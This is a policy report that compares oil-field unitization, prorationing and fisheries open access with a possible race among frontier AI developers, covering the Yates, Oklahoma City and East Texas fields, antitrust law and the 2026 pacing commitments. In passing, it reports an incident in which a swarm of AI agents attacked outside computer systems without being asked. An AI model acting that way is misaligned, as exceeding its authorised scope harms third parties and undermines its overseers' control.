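# Oil-field unitization and the race to fish as precedents for ending AI races

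## The rule of capture and why it produces a race

Under oil-field unitization, one operator runs a whole underground reservoir, and the owners share costs and revenues by a formula. It is one of several ways in which producers and governments stopped oil companies from racing each other to pump out a reservoir they had all drilled into. In the race to fish, boats similarly try to land as much as they can from a shared stock before other boats do. Oil reservoirs and fish stocks are both common pools, meaning that many can draw on them and each unit taken leaves less for the others. The two histories bear on artificial intelligence because its leading developers also compete on speed, and people disagree about whether those developers could slow down without a law to hold them to it.

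The races to pump oil and to catch fish both grew out of the rule of capture, the legal rule that oil, gas or fish belong to whoever takes possession of them first.

### From wild animals to gas wells

Roman law already gave an ownerless animal to the person who caught it. American lawyers usually start with *Pierson v. Post*, which a New York court decided in 1805. Lodowick Post and his hounds were chasing a fox near Southampton when Jesse Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued, arguing that the chase had made the fox his, and lost. The judges' reasons, which Norvell quotes in *The History of Oil and Gas Conservation Legislation in Arkansas*, were certainty and "preserving peace and order in society". Rewarding capture gives certainty because it is easy to see who has the animal, whereas people can dispute for years who was chasing it.

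English judges reached a similar result for underground water. In *Acton v. Blundell* (1843), a coal operator's pits drained a neighbouring spinning mill's wells dry. The mill owner wanted the protection that the law gave to users of a surface stream. Low recounts in *The Rule of Capture* that the court refused because nobody could see or know how water moved below ground, so nobody could have a definite enough right to it. Nothing in the case suggests that the coal operator had any use for the water, but American courts later applied the reasoning to neighbours who wanted the same resource.

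The American oil industry began with a well in Pennsylvania in 1859, in a country where whoever owns the surface also owns the minerals below it. That principle works for coal, which stays in place, but gas can move from under one property to another. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court addressed this problem in 1889 in *Westmoreland & Cambria Natural Gas Co. v. De Witt*, a dispute over a lease. According to Cane's brief of the case, the company had built a well on a man's land and was holding the gas in reserve, and the landowner then leased to somebody else and tried to get the company off. The judges compared water, oil and gas to wild animals, since all of them can escape without the owner's consent. If a neighbour drills on his own land and taps your gas, they wrote, "it is no longer yours, but his." The remark was a dictum, meaning that the court did not need it to settle the dispute, but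 other courts relied on it widely.

In 1907 the same court ruled on an actual case, in which a gas company had drilled about 35 feet from a property line. The evidence showed that three quarters of the well's gas would come from under the neighbour's farm. The judges said the neighbour could do "nothing, only go and do likewise," and added that this might not be the best rule but that nobody had given them a better one. Drillers call a well drilled in self-defence an offset well. Kramer, in *Unitization*, treats the offset well as a corollary of the rule of capture, because an owner who does not drill risks losing the oil to the wells next door.

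The race to drain shared oil fields was running well before any court approved it, according to Daintith (2013) in *The dog that did not bark in the night*. American oil lawyers have tended to blame judges for the waste, on the grounds that they relied on a poor analogy with foxes. But within two years of the first well, drillers could see that a new hole close to a good well might kill it or divert its flow. The first reported direct challenge to the practice came in 1897, in Ohio. Courts in two other states had accepted capture in 1886 and 1889, but only in passing, after a quarter of a century in which people had drained their neighbours and apparently nobody had brought the issue to a court that reported it. The precedent therefore applies more widely, because a race of this sort can start wherever nobody has a right to hold the others back, or nobody uses that right.

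Low cites the law professor Eugene Kuntz, who defended the rule by arguing that a person who takes the financial risk of drilling should have some assurance of enjoying the result. Norvell reports a similar modern defence, that the rule encourages people to look for oil. The rule is still in force. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in January 2020 that, with conditions, it covers gas wells that use hydraulic fracturing, as the law firm K&L Gates reported.

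### Why haste leaves oil in the ground

Oil sits in the pores of sandstone, under a seal of impermeable rock, usually with gas above it and water below. The pressure is several times that of the atmosphere. When a drill opens the rock, oil and gas flow towards the opening, where the pressure is lower, even across property lines. The flow of oil from under one owner's land to a neighbour's well is called drainage.

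The same pressure lifts the oil to the surface. In some reservoirs it comes from a gas cap, which expands downward as oil leaves and pushes the rest towards the wells. In others it comes from gas dissolved in the oil, which expands as the pressure drops, or from water pressing up from underneath. Norvell notes that these water-drive fields can yield an especially high share of their oil. Many fields combine these sources. Every well in a field draws on the same limited stock of energy, so an owner who wastes it wastes the neighbours' as well.

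Rapid pumping uses up that stock early. As the pressure falls, gas comes out of solution, as it does in an opened bottle of soda water, and escapes up the well without pushing much oil ahead of it. Gas from above and water from below also break through to the busiest wells in channels and cones, bypassing pockets of oil. Some of that oil is lost for good, and some can be recovered only at high cost. Slow, even withdrawal keeps the boundaries between gas, oil and water moving together, so less oil is stranded.

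Early operators did not know most of this. They let wells flow wide open, and many vented the gas, partly because nobody would buy it and partly because they believed a well had to release its gas before it would produce oil. Norvell dates a general understanding of reservoir pressure to the late 1920s, when engineers began to measure it at the bottom of wells. Some of the early waste therefore came from ignorance rather than the race.

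Better knowledge did not stop the drilling, though. In 1926 and 1929 the Federal Oil Conservation Board, a US government body, estimated that competitive extraction recovered only 20 to 25 percent of the oil, while controlled withdrawal could recover 85 to 90 percent. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins 1984) quotes those estimates. The upper one deserves some caution because reservoir engineering was still new. The same economists also collected figures on the race's above-ground costs, which do not depend on uncertain estimates of underground conditions.

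One example is the Hendrick field in West Texas. Drillers found it in June 1927, and companies exploited it almost without restriction until the following May. They drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each, when one for every 80 acres would have drained the field rapidly. The seven unneeded wells on each 80 acres cost about $400,000. The field then lost pressure, so companies had to spend 10 cents a barrel pumping oil that would otherwise have flowed unaided until late in the field's life. In the first five months of 1928, they also roughly doubled storage capacity at Hendrick to 11 million barrels, at a cost of $3.8 million. On the neighbouring Yates field, where producers had privately agreed to limit output, storage came to 783,000 barrels and cost $274,000, although Yates was larger and eventually produced more oil.

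Hendrick was not an extreme case. Norvell cites an expert opinion that 1,500 wells could have drained the East Texas field, which had an estimated 17,200 in 1965. Low mentions a report of 27 wells on a single acre in one East Texas field, and describes the "Texas spite fence", a dense row of wells right beside a boundary. Leases added to the hurry because landowners who feared drainage wrote short ones that expired unless production began quickly. These landowners also preferred not to lease to a company already working the tract next door, which put more companies on the same reservoir. Operators who could find no buyer kept producing, into open earthen pits if necessary, because oil left in the ground would go to the neighbours.

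### Two leases over one reservoir

An invented example shows why sensible people behave like this. Two owners, A and B, hold equal leases over one reservoir, and each can pump slowly or fast. The table gives each owner's total recovery in millions of barrels, with A's listed first.

| | B pumps slowly | B pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A pumps slowly** | 5 and 5 | 2 and 6 |
| **A pumps fast** | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

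If B pumps slowly, A gets 6 million barrels by pumping fast and 5 million by pumping slowly. If B pumps fast, A gets 3 million by pumping fast and 2 million by pumping slowly. Pumping fast is A's best choice in either case, and because the table is symmetrical, it is B's best choice too. They end up with 3 million barrels each instead of 5 million, and the 4 million barrels they would have recovered by both pumping slowly stay in the rock.

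Even an owner who is not greedy and only wants to avoid being drained will pump fast, because an owner who pumps slowly beside a fast neighbour ends up with 2 million barrels. A promise does not help much, because if A believes that B will pump slowly, A gains a million barrels by cheating. A penalty on fast pumping worth more than a million barrels would make slow pumping the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Common ownership would also work, since a single owner of both leases compares totals of 10, 8 and 6 million barrels and has no reason to hurry.

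The example assumes that each neighbour chooses only once. Neighbours who can watch each other's wells month after month can respond to a breach of an agreement by breaching it too, and that threat sometimes keeps the agreement in place.

It also assumes that the owners are alike, which is a bigger simplification. Libecap and Wiggins point out that a small operator has little oil under its own lease and depends more on draining oil from its neighbors, which it does faster by pumping faster. Such a firm may do better out of the race than out of restraint, even when restraint would raise the total, so it may not want the race to end.

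### Boats that enter until nothing is left over

In fishing, the number of competitors is not fixed. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon saw the result in the summer of 1951, when he surveyed Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for a government board. The number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially, but landings had not risen in years, and most of the fishermen were poor. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, use archives to trace how he turned that observation into a theory.

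Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that what people called depletion or overexploitation at sea was a sign that the sea yielded no economic rent. Rent here means the value of the catch minus the cost of the boats, gear and labour. Rent dissipation is the loss of that value through the cost and waste of racing for it.

In the model, the fish population *P* falls as the catch *L* rises: *P* = *a* − *bL*. The catch depends on the fishing effort *E* and the fish population: *L* = *cEP*. Cost is proportional to effort, *C* = *qE*. Subtracting cost from the catch, measured in money, leaves *R* = *L* − *C*. Putting the first equation into the second gives *L* = *acE*/(1 + *bcE*), so each new boat adds to the total catch, but less than the boat before it.

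In an invented example, each boat costs $1,000 a season, and 100 boats land fish worth $200,000. Each boat takes in $2,000, and the fishery as a whole makes a profit of $100,000, the most it can make. The owner of a 101st boat would take in about $1,990, for a profit of $990. But the value of the fleet's total catch would rise by only $995, because the rest of the new boat's fish would otherwise have gone to the other boats. The extra boat therefore loses the fishery $5 even though its owner profits. Boats keep joining until 300 of them land fish worth $300,000 at a cost of $300,000, leaving no profit.

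Those 300 boats land more fish than the 100 did, and the stock has not collapsed, so the whole loss is wasted effort. This result comes from the equations, which don't properly account for how fish breed. Parent and colleagues credit the biologist Milner Schaefer with adding such an account three years later. They also found that Gordon had wavered between developing a tool for managing real fisheries and making a general argument, and had settled on the argument. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, an article in Choices, is blunter and traces the incoherence of later policy to a simple and flawed paper. It seems fair to use the model to explain which way open access pushes a fishery, but not to forecast what will happen in any particular one. Even in theory, open access dissipates all of a fishery's value only if the fishers are all alike. When some are better at fishing than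 others, part of the value survives, as Karpoff (2021) notes in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*.

The argument implies that one competitor's good intentions won't conserve a shared resource, because rivals will take whatever it leaves. Karpoff quotes a 1919 report on Alaska's salmon canneries, in which two government biologists wrote that whatever fish a single canner spared for spawning, his competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans."

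People who accept this much still draw different lessons from it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" made the problem famous, blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity and called for coercion. Karpoff instead blames the lack of exclusive rights. A secure right to the fish, with the power to keep others out, removes the reason to race without detailed rules about nets and seasons. Someone still has to enforce that right, so Hardin and Karpoff disagree more about the kind of law needed than about whether one is needed. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop object more fundamentally that economists have confused common property with unrestricted access, when institutions based on common property have managed natural resources usefully since the earliest economies. If they are right, sharing a resource does not have to lead to a race, and institutions other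 than statutes can prevent one.

### How much of the damage a producer counts

The two-lease field and the open fishery are ends of one scale. Libecap and Wiggins give the condition that connects them, and a simplified version is easy to derive. Let *Q* be the output of the whole field and *c*(*Q*) the cost per barrel, which rises with *Q* because faster pumping lowers the pressure for everyone. One more barrel sells for the price *p* and costs *c*(*Q*) to produce. It also raises the cost of every other barrel in the field by a little, *c*′(*Q*), so that the damage across the field comes to *Q*·*c*′(*Q*). A firm with a share *S* of the output feels only its own part of that. It expands until

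*p* = *c* + *S*·*Q*·*c*′(*Q*),

while a sole owner, whose share is 1, stops earlier, where

*p* = *c* + *Q*·*c*′(*Q*).

A firm with a twentieth of the field therefore ignores nineteen twentieths of the harm it does. As a firm's share approaches zero, the last term disappears, and firms expand production until price equals average cost and no rent is left, as in Gordon's fishery.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose oil sells at $1 a barrel and each barrel costs 20 cents to produce, plus one cent for every thousand barrels the field produces in a day. If the firms are equal and each takes the others' output as given, the condition gives these results.

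| Firms in the field | Part of the damage each firm counts | Barrels a day | Net value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 40,000 | $16,000 |
| 2 | one half | 53,300 | $14,200 |
| 4 | one quarter | 64,000 | $10,200 |
| 19 | about one twentieth | 76,000 | $3,000 |
| very many | almost none | 80,000 | almost nothing |

Two firms are enough to start a race, as Karpoff says of two fishers, but in this example they waste only about a ninth of the value, while nineteen firms waste four fifths. These figures depend on the invented cost curve, and the model leaves out needless wells and oil lost for good. In general, though, a few large producers have much more reason to hold back than many small ones. The large producers cannot solve the problem by cutting only their own output, because small firms would then expand, so any restraint has to bind the small firms too.

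### Three remedies, and the claim about AI

Governments and producers have tried three kinds of remedy. A regulator can cap the total that a field or fleet may take in a given period. The law can go further and divide that total into secure shares. Under fishing quotas, for example, each holder decides when, where and how to take its share, according to the Hoover Institution. Producers can also merge their operations, as in unitization, where each owner gives up the right to drill and receives a proportion of the proceeds, according to a summary published by Resources.

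This report examines the claim that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time, including those not yet released) are in a similar race, and that only binding law can end it. The comparison holds to the extent that a developer keeps most of the gains from speed, bears little of the harm, and would only fall behind its rivals if it slowed down alone. This predicament is behind the calls in 2026 to pace AI, or deliberately limit how fast its capability advances. The comparison is weaker if developers want a lasting lead rather than a share of a pool. The claim that only binding law can end a race is easier to check against the record, because it fails wherever producers stopped racing without being legally required to, as they did for a while at Yates.

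## When producers restrained themselves without law

Yates was one of five oil fields that Libecap and Wiggins compared to learn when producers could end a race by private agreement. The five were the largest found in Texas and Oklahoma between 1926 and 1935, and Libecap and Wiggins used the trade press of the time to trace which firms agreed to limit output and which kept their word. The firms mostly bargained over prorationing, which limits a field's total output and divides it among producers who each keep operating. They found it easier to agree on than a merger because nobody had to put a final value on each lease.

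The economists expected firms to agree more easily where a few large ones dominated. They measured this with the numbers equivalent, the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. It is one divided by the sum of the firms' squared shares. At Yates, six firms had completed 17 wells when they reached their agreement. The Mid Kansas Oil Company owned 12 of the wells, or 71 percent, which leaves one for each of the other five firms. The squared shares add up to (12² + 5 × 1²)/17², or 149/289, which gives a numbers equivalent of 1.9. Yates was therefore about as concentrated as a field with two equal firms.

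| Field | Numbers equivalent | Firms | Time from discovery to private agreement | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | 6 | 2 months | Full, under the private agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | 10 or 18 | 1 month | Good at first, then violations on small lots until the state intervened |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | 18 | None completed | Full, but only under state control |
| Seminole | 14.0 | 27 | None completed | Full, but only under state control |
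| East Texas | 64.6 | 147 | None completed | None, except under military occupation in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

For Oklahoma City, Libecap and Wiggins concluded that firms completed private agreements when the numbers equivalent was below about 5, and that state enforcement brought compliance when it was about 10 to 12. On less concentrated fields, the state could not control production without troops.

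Five fields are too few to establish those thresholds. None lies between 5 and 10, so private agreement could stop working anywhere in that gap, and Seminole was already outside the range of 10 to 12 when the state brought it under control. The ranking is more convincing than the thresholds. Drilling costs don't explain it, because Yates and East Texas had the cheapest wells but opposite outcomes. Size doesn't explain it either, because Oklahoma City and East Texas were the two biggest producers and only one had an early agreement.

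Theory also gives some support to the idea that producers restrain themselves more easily when there are few of them. In the economist Reinhard Selten's 1973 model, up to four equal firms all find it worth joining a cartel. With six or more, a firm usually does better by staying out while the others cut back.

### Yates and Oklahoma City

The Yates operators agreed on well spacing, a production total for the field and a quota for each firm. This may have taken longer than two months, because Libecap and Wiggins give two dates for the field's discovery, July 1927 and 1926. If 1926 is right, the bargaining lasted at least eight months.

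The first quotas depended on the number of wells, so firms drilled more of them. The operators then switched to quotas based on productive acreage, which drilling could not change, and hired an umpire to monitor compliance and arbitrate disputes. The agreement held even though one small firm, Simms, opposed the acreage rule. Simms's wells were well placed to drain oil from neighbouring land, which gave it 9 percent of the field's potential output from 6 percent of the land.

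Output at Yates stayed below 150,000 barrels a day, although by October 1928 the field's estimated potential was 4 million. That estimate is too high, because engineers tested each well fully open for only a short time, and pressure would have dropped if all the wells had stayed open. Still, producers held back a lot of oil. High drilling costs were not the reason, since a well at Yates cost $15,000, about a quarter of the price at Hendrick.

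By July 1928 there were 20 firms on the field, and the numbers equivalent had risen to 5.9. But the agreement was no longer purely private, because the Yates operators had asked Texas regulators to enforce it after the regulators intervened at Hendrick in May. Libecap and Wiggins attribute the request to fear of antitrust prosecution, not to a failure of the contract. Yates therefore provides less than a year of evidence that producers can restrain themselves without the state.

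In December 1928 the Indian Territory Illuminating Oil Company held 67 percent of the acreage in the Oklahoma City field, and within a month the operators had agreed to limit the number of wells. Each well had to go down 6,400 feet and cost $155,000, so every operator could save money by drilling fewer. The operators also closed wells for fixed periods. Then exploration extended the field under the city, where the land was divided into town lots. These attracted small firms, which had the most to gain from draining oil from under their neighbors' land. By February 1932 the field had 57 more firms than in December 1929, and 45 of the newcomers owned fewer than five wells each. As early as September 1929, the larger operators had asked the state to limit output because they could no longer maintain a consensus.

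The numbers equivalent rose only from 5.0 in December 1929 to 6.3 three years later, because it is calculated from squared market shares, which give small firms very little weight. Small entrants can therefore break an agreement while the usual measure of concentration still indicates that a few firms dominate the market.

By September 1931, large firms in Oklahoma City had produced 3.6 million barrels less than their legal quotas allowed. Over the two years from September 1930, published sources named 16 firms that challenged or broke the limits, all of them small.

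### Larger groups that governed themselves

Groups of about a hundred competitors have sometimes restrained themselves, although the oil cases alone suggest that they never could. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected such cases, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described one at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers shared an inshore fishery. In the early 1970s they fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets.

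Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a rota. Each September the fishers drew lots for named sites, which were far enough apart that nets at one did not block the fish from the next. Every boat moved one site east each day, and after January one site west, so everyone had a turn at the good sites. If someone took a good site out of turn, the fisher due there would notice and object, so the fishers needed no paid inspectors. The rota stopped the race for positions but did not limit the total catch.

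Ostrom compared successes like this with failures and listed the conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knew who could use the resource and where it ended.
- The rules suited local conditions, and what people gave up was in proportion to what they got.
- Most of the people who had to follow the rules could take part in changing them.
- The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users.
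- Penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences.
- People had a cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government did not challenge the group's right to make its own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups worked within bigger ones.

These findings overlap with the oil research. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* compares Ostrom's work with Libecap's and finds the same influences in both: the group's makeup, how much its members know, and whether each gets a proportionate share.

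The first condition is the ability to keep newcomers out, which Oklahoma City lost. Lobster fishers in Maine kept them out by force. According to the anthropologist James Acheson in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988), the fishers of each harbour defended their own grounds. They might first tie a warning knot on an intruder's buoy, and later cut the intruder's traps loose. This was coercion without the state's backing, since cutting another person's traps is illegal. State law also protected small and egg-bearing lobsters, so the fishers were not managing the stock entirely by themselves.

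Yates met several of Ostrom's conditions. The operators had quotas in proportion to their land, a monitor they had chosen and a way to settle disputes. They were much less sure that the government would leave them alone.

### Why antitrust law made agreements risky

When oil producers agree to pump less, they may save a reservoir, but they also make oil scarcer and can push up its price. A conservation agreement can therefore look just like a cartel.

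Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But courts condemn a few kinds outright, without considering the reasons for them, and an agreement among rivals to limit output is a standard example.

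A safety argument may not help even when a court is willing to weigh the reasons for a restraint. An association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more generously, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

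The legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. If each laboratory decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, though a laboratory that stops alone achieves little. A formal pact carries the most risk. As a middle option, each laboratory could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses, much as the Yates umpire did his job. Felstead considers this arrangement more defensible, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to work, but a plaintiff could use each of them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

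### What AI developers promised in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. By the summer of 2026 the companies were discussing a pause. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

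On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stressed that the signers were asking for preparation, not an immediate change of pace. The signers said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

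Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

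Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and wrote that parts of the second would need government support.

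The heads of three rival companies replied within hours, and Berkowitz (2026) collected their answers in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The article also includes a challenge from David Sacks, a former Trump official, who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise people would know the call was a bid to control regulation.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to two measures with a deadline of 31 December.

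| Who | What they committed to | What they left open or conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the July statement | Nothing about their employers' pace | Government support for an international effort to build pacing tools |
| Anthropic | Ongoing access for outside evaluators | Limits on speed, which depend on other companies and on governments |
| OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators | Sam Altman agreed on "the need to pace the frontier" but gave no rate |
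| Google DeepMind | No specific measure in its reply | Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction and said the details needed work |
| SpaceXAI | No specific measure in its reply | Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right" |
| The six companies under the Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may advance. It is as if the Yates operators had hired their umpire before agreeing on quotas. An umpire is still useful at that stage, because companies are unlikely to accept limits that nobody can check.

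Sometimes a single company restrained itself. Altman said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI also said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). The effect did not last long, since by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was evaluating a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

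### How closely frontier AI resembles Yates

AI companies at first look concentrated enough for the comparison with oil producers to hold. Shares of computing power or revenue would measure this best, but staff numbers give a rough idea. thezvi quotes a July 2026 LinkedIn count of 10,473 people at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google's AI operation and 5,567 at Anthropic. By this report's calculation, those three have a numbers equivalent of 2.8, well inside the range where oil producers reached private agreements.

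The result, and with it the resemblance to Yates, depends heavily on which developers are counted. If Meta and SpaceXAI each had as many people working on frontier AI as Anthropic has staff, the numbers equivalent would be 4.6. Adding six Chinese developers of the same assumed size would raise it to 10.2, about the same as at Hendrick, where the firms completed no private agreement.

Even in the three-company version, no AI company is in Mid Kansas's position. A firm with 71 percent of the wells bears most of the damage from overproduction, so it has a strong reason to organise restraint and tolerate a few cheats. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people outside the industry, whereas the oil firms lost their own oil and money. Concentration by itself would therefore give AI companies less reason to hold back than it gave the firms at Yates.

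New entrants also make voluntary restraint harder. Only two landowners held the surface at Yates, which helped keep operations concentrated, while the town lots of Oklahoma City let in dozens of small firms. In AI, access to advanced chips may determine who can enter, as access to land did in the oil fields. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Chip controls would not keep everyone out, however, and Axios reported that Chinese models that anyone can download were narrowing the gap. Amodei accepted that companies in democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allowed.

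The Yates umpire also had an easier job than an AI inspector would. Wells stand in the open, and an inspector can measure their output. An AI company can improve a model for months before outsiders know it exists. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it had not released could find security flaws people had missed for nearly two decades. Evaluators inside the companies could reduce this problem if they saw training as well as finished models, as Amodei proposed.

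The two cases are most alike in antitrust law. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs relied on public statements and press reports and had no leaked documents. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies understood the legal risk and Altman's as proof of intent.

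The companies also asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, and officials were suspicious. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether companies that wanted both safety rules and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit that conserves a resource can also protect the firms already using it.

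Some cooperation may be possible without a general antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller describes several existing legal routes and argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill from July 2026, would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about security risks such as model theft. Such exchanges are a much more limited form of cooperation than an agreement on how fast to build AI.

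Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at set thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. The Yates operators also turned to the state for legal protection, but Texas set different terms, basing half of each quota on the number of wells. Firms immediately drilled 51 more, at a cost of $750,000.

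## State limits on oil output: East Texas, 1930 to 1935

At Yates, Texas regulators took over an agreement that the operators had already made, but in East Texas they had to impose an output limit on hundreds of firms that had no such agreement. For more than two years, operators kept breaking the limit despite inspectors, new statutes and soldiers. They began to comply only after the federal government made it a crime to ship the excess oil out of the state.

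Drillers found the East Texas field in October 1930. The oil lay only 3,500 feet down, a well cost about $26,000, and almost every well struck oil. Many small owners held the land, so small firms could get leases and moved in quickly. By early 1933 the field had over 1,000 firms and 10,000 wells. Libecap and Wiggins put its output at 738,035 barrels a day in August 1931 and at a peak of 1,074,180 in May 1933.

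All this oil reached the market during the Depression. By the summer of 1931 it sold for 6 cents a barrel, although it cost about 80 cents to produce, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. Some desperate operators pumped even more to make back a little money. Governor Ross Sterling, a former president of the Humble oil company, proposed a voluntary limit of 200,000 barrels a day for the field, with a special allowance for small operators. The plan failed. William Farish of Humble did not believe the industry could regulate itself: "No one in the industry today has sense enough or knows enough."

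### Orders that did not survive in court

The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, was responsible for limiting output and began to regulate the field in April 1931. An umpire set and policed the quotas. All the firms were supposed to share the cost, but only large firms paid. Humble and Gulf, the two largest, tried to enforce the quotas themselves by offering higher prices to firms that complied and refusing to buy oil produced above quota. Four of the 24 largest operators told the legislature that they would support any bill to limit output, whatever quotas it gave them.

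Small firms held 85 percent of the leases, and many of them fought the limit because it threatened their output. Seven firms in one lawsuit had only 94 acres between them but were producing 50,000 barrels a day. That was roughly 500 barrels an acre, compared with a field average of 10, and most of the oil came from under their neighbours' land. Libecap and Wiggins found more than 50 firms that sued over the limits or broke them between 1931 and 1933, and only one of these was among the 24 largest firms.

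These suits often succeeded because Texas law let the Railroad Commission prevent physical waste, such as oil stranded by falling pressure, but not economic waste, such as a glut that ruined the price. In the summer of 1931, in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission*, a federal court agreed with a producer that the commission had exceeded this power. That August, the legislature passed an act that strengthened the commission's power to prevent physical waste but still forbade it to tie limits to market demand. Many Texans suspected that such limits would help big business and raise the price of gasoline.

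An AI regulator could face the same problem. If a statute allowed limits on AI only to prevent cyberattacks, for instance, developers could challenge a general slowdown by arguing that it served some other purpose. They would have a good chance of winning if officials had publicly said so.

### Soldiers in the oil field

On 14 August 1931, 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask Governor Sterling for martial law. Oklahoma's governor had already sent troops into two oil fields in his state. Two days after the meeting, Sterling declared four Texas counties in a state of insurrection and sent about 1,100 National Guardsmen to shut down the wells. Their commander, Jacob Wolters, had just appeared before the legislature on behalf of the Texas Company, another large oil producer, so small operators had some reason to doubt that the troops were impartial.

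The shutdown worked while it lasted. Time's *East Texas Prorated* reported that about 1,800 wells reopened after 19 days, each limited to 225 barrels a day. The Railroad Commission had limited the whole field to 400,000 barrels a day, and the price rose from 2 cents a barrel to 85 cents almost overnight.

In October a group of leaseholders went to federal court. The judge temporarily barred the Railroad Commission from holding their wells below 5,000 barrels a day each, about thirty times the limit then in force. Sterling responded by issuing the commission's limit of 165 barrels as a military order, which he argued the courts could not review. He then cut the limit to 150 barrels, then 125, and later 100.

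The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Governor Sterling in *Sterling v. Constantin* in December 1932. The justices accepted a lower court's findings that there had been no uprising, that the ordinary courts were open, and that the only interference with them was General Wolters's refusal to obey the injunction. They agreed that a state may reasonably regulate oil production to prevent waste, and had upheld Oklahoma's limits a few months before. But they would not let a governor declare an emergency in order to do what a judge had just forbidden.

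Libecap and Wiggins write that Sterling closed the field under martial law a second time, in December 1932. Time's contemporary report, *Courts & Oil*, says instead that Sterling withdrew his troops after losing in the Supreme Court and had the Railroad Commission order the shutdown. More than 90 percent of the field's 9,300 wells stopped producing. Time's version is more likely, since using martial law again days after that ruling would have openly defied the Court.

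By then the commission had better legal support. In November 1932 the legislature had finally allowed it to limit output to market demand. Opinion among producers had changed too, because low prices and falling reservoir pressure were hurting small firms as well. As early as June, 90 percent of East Texas operators had asked for limits to return.

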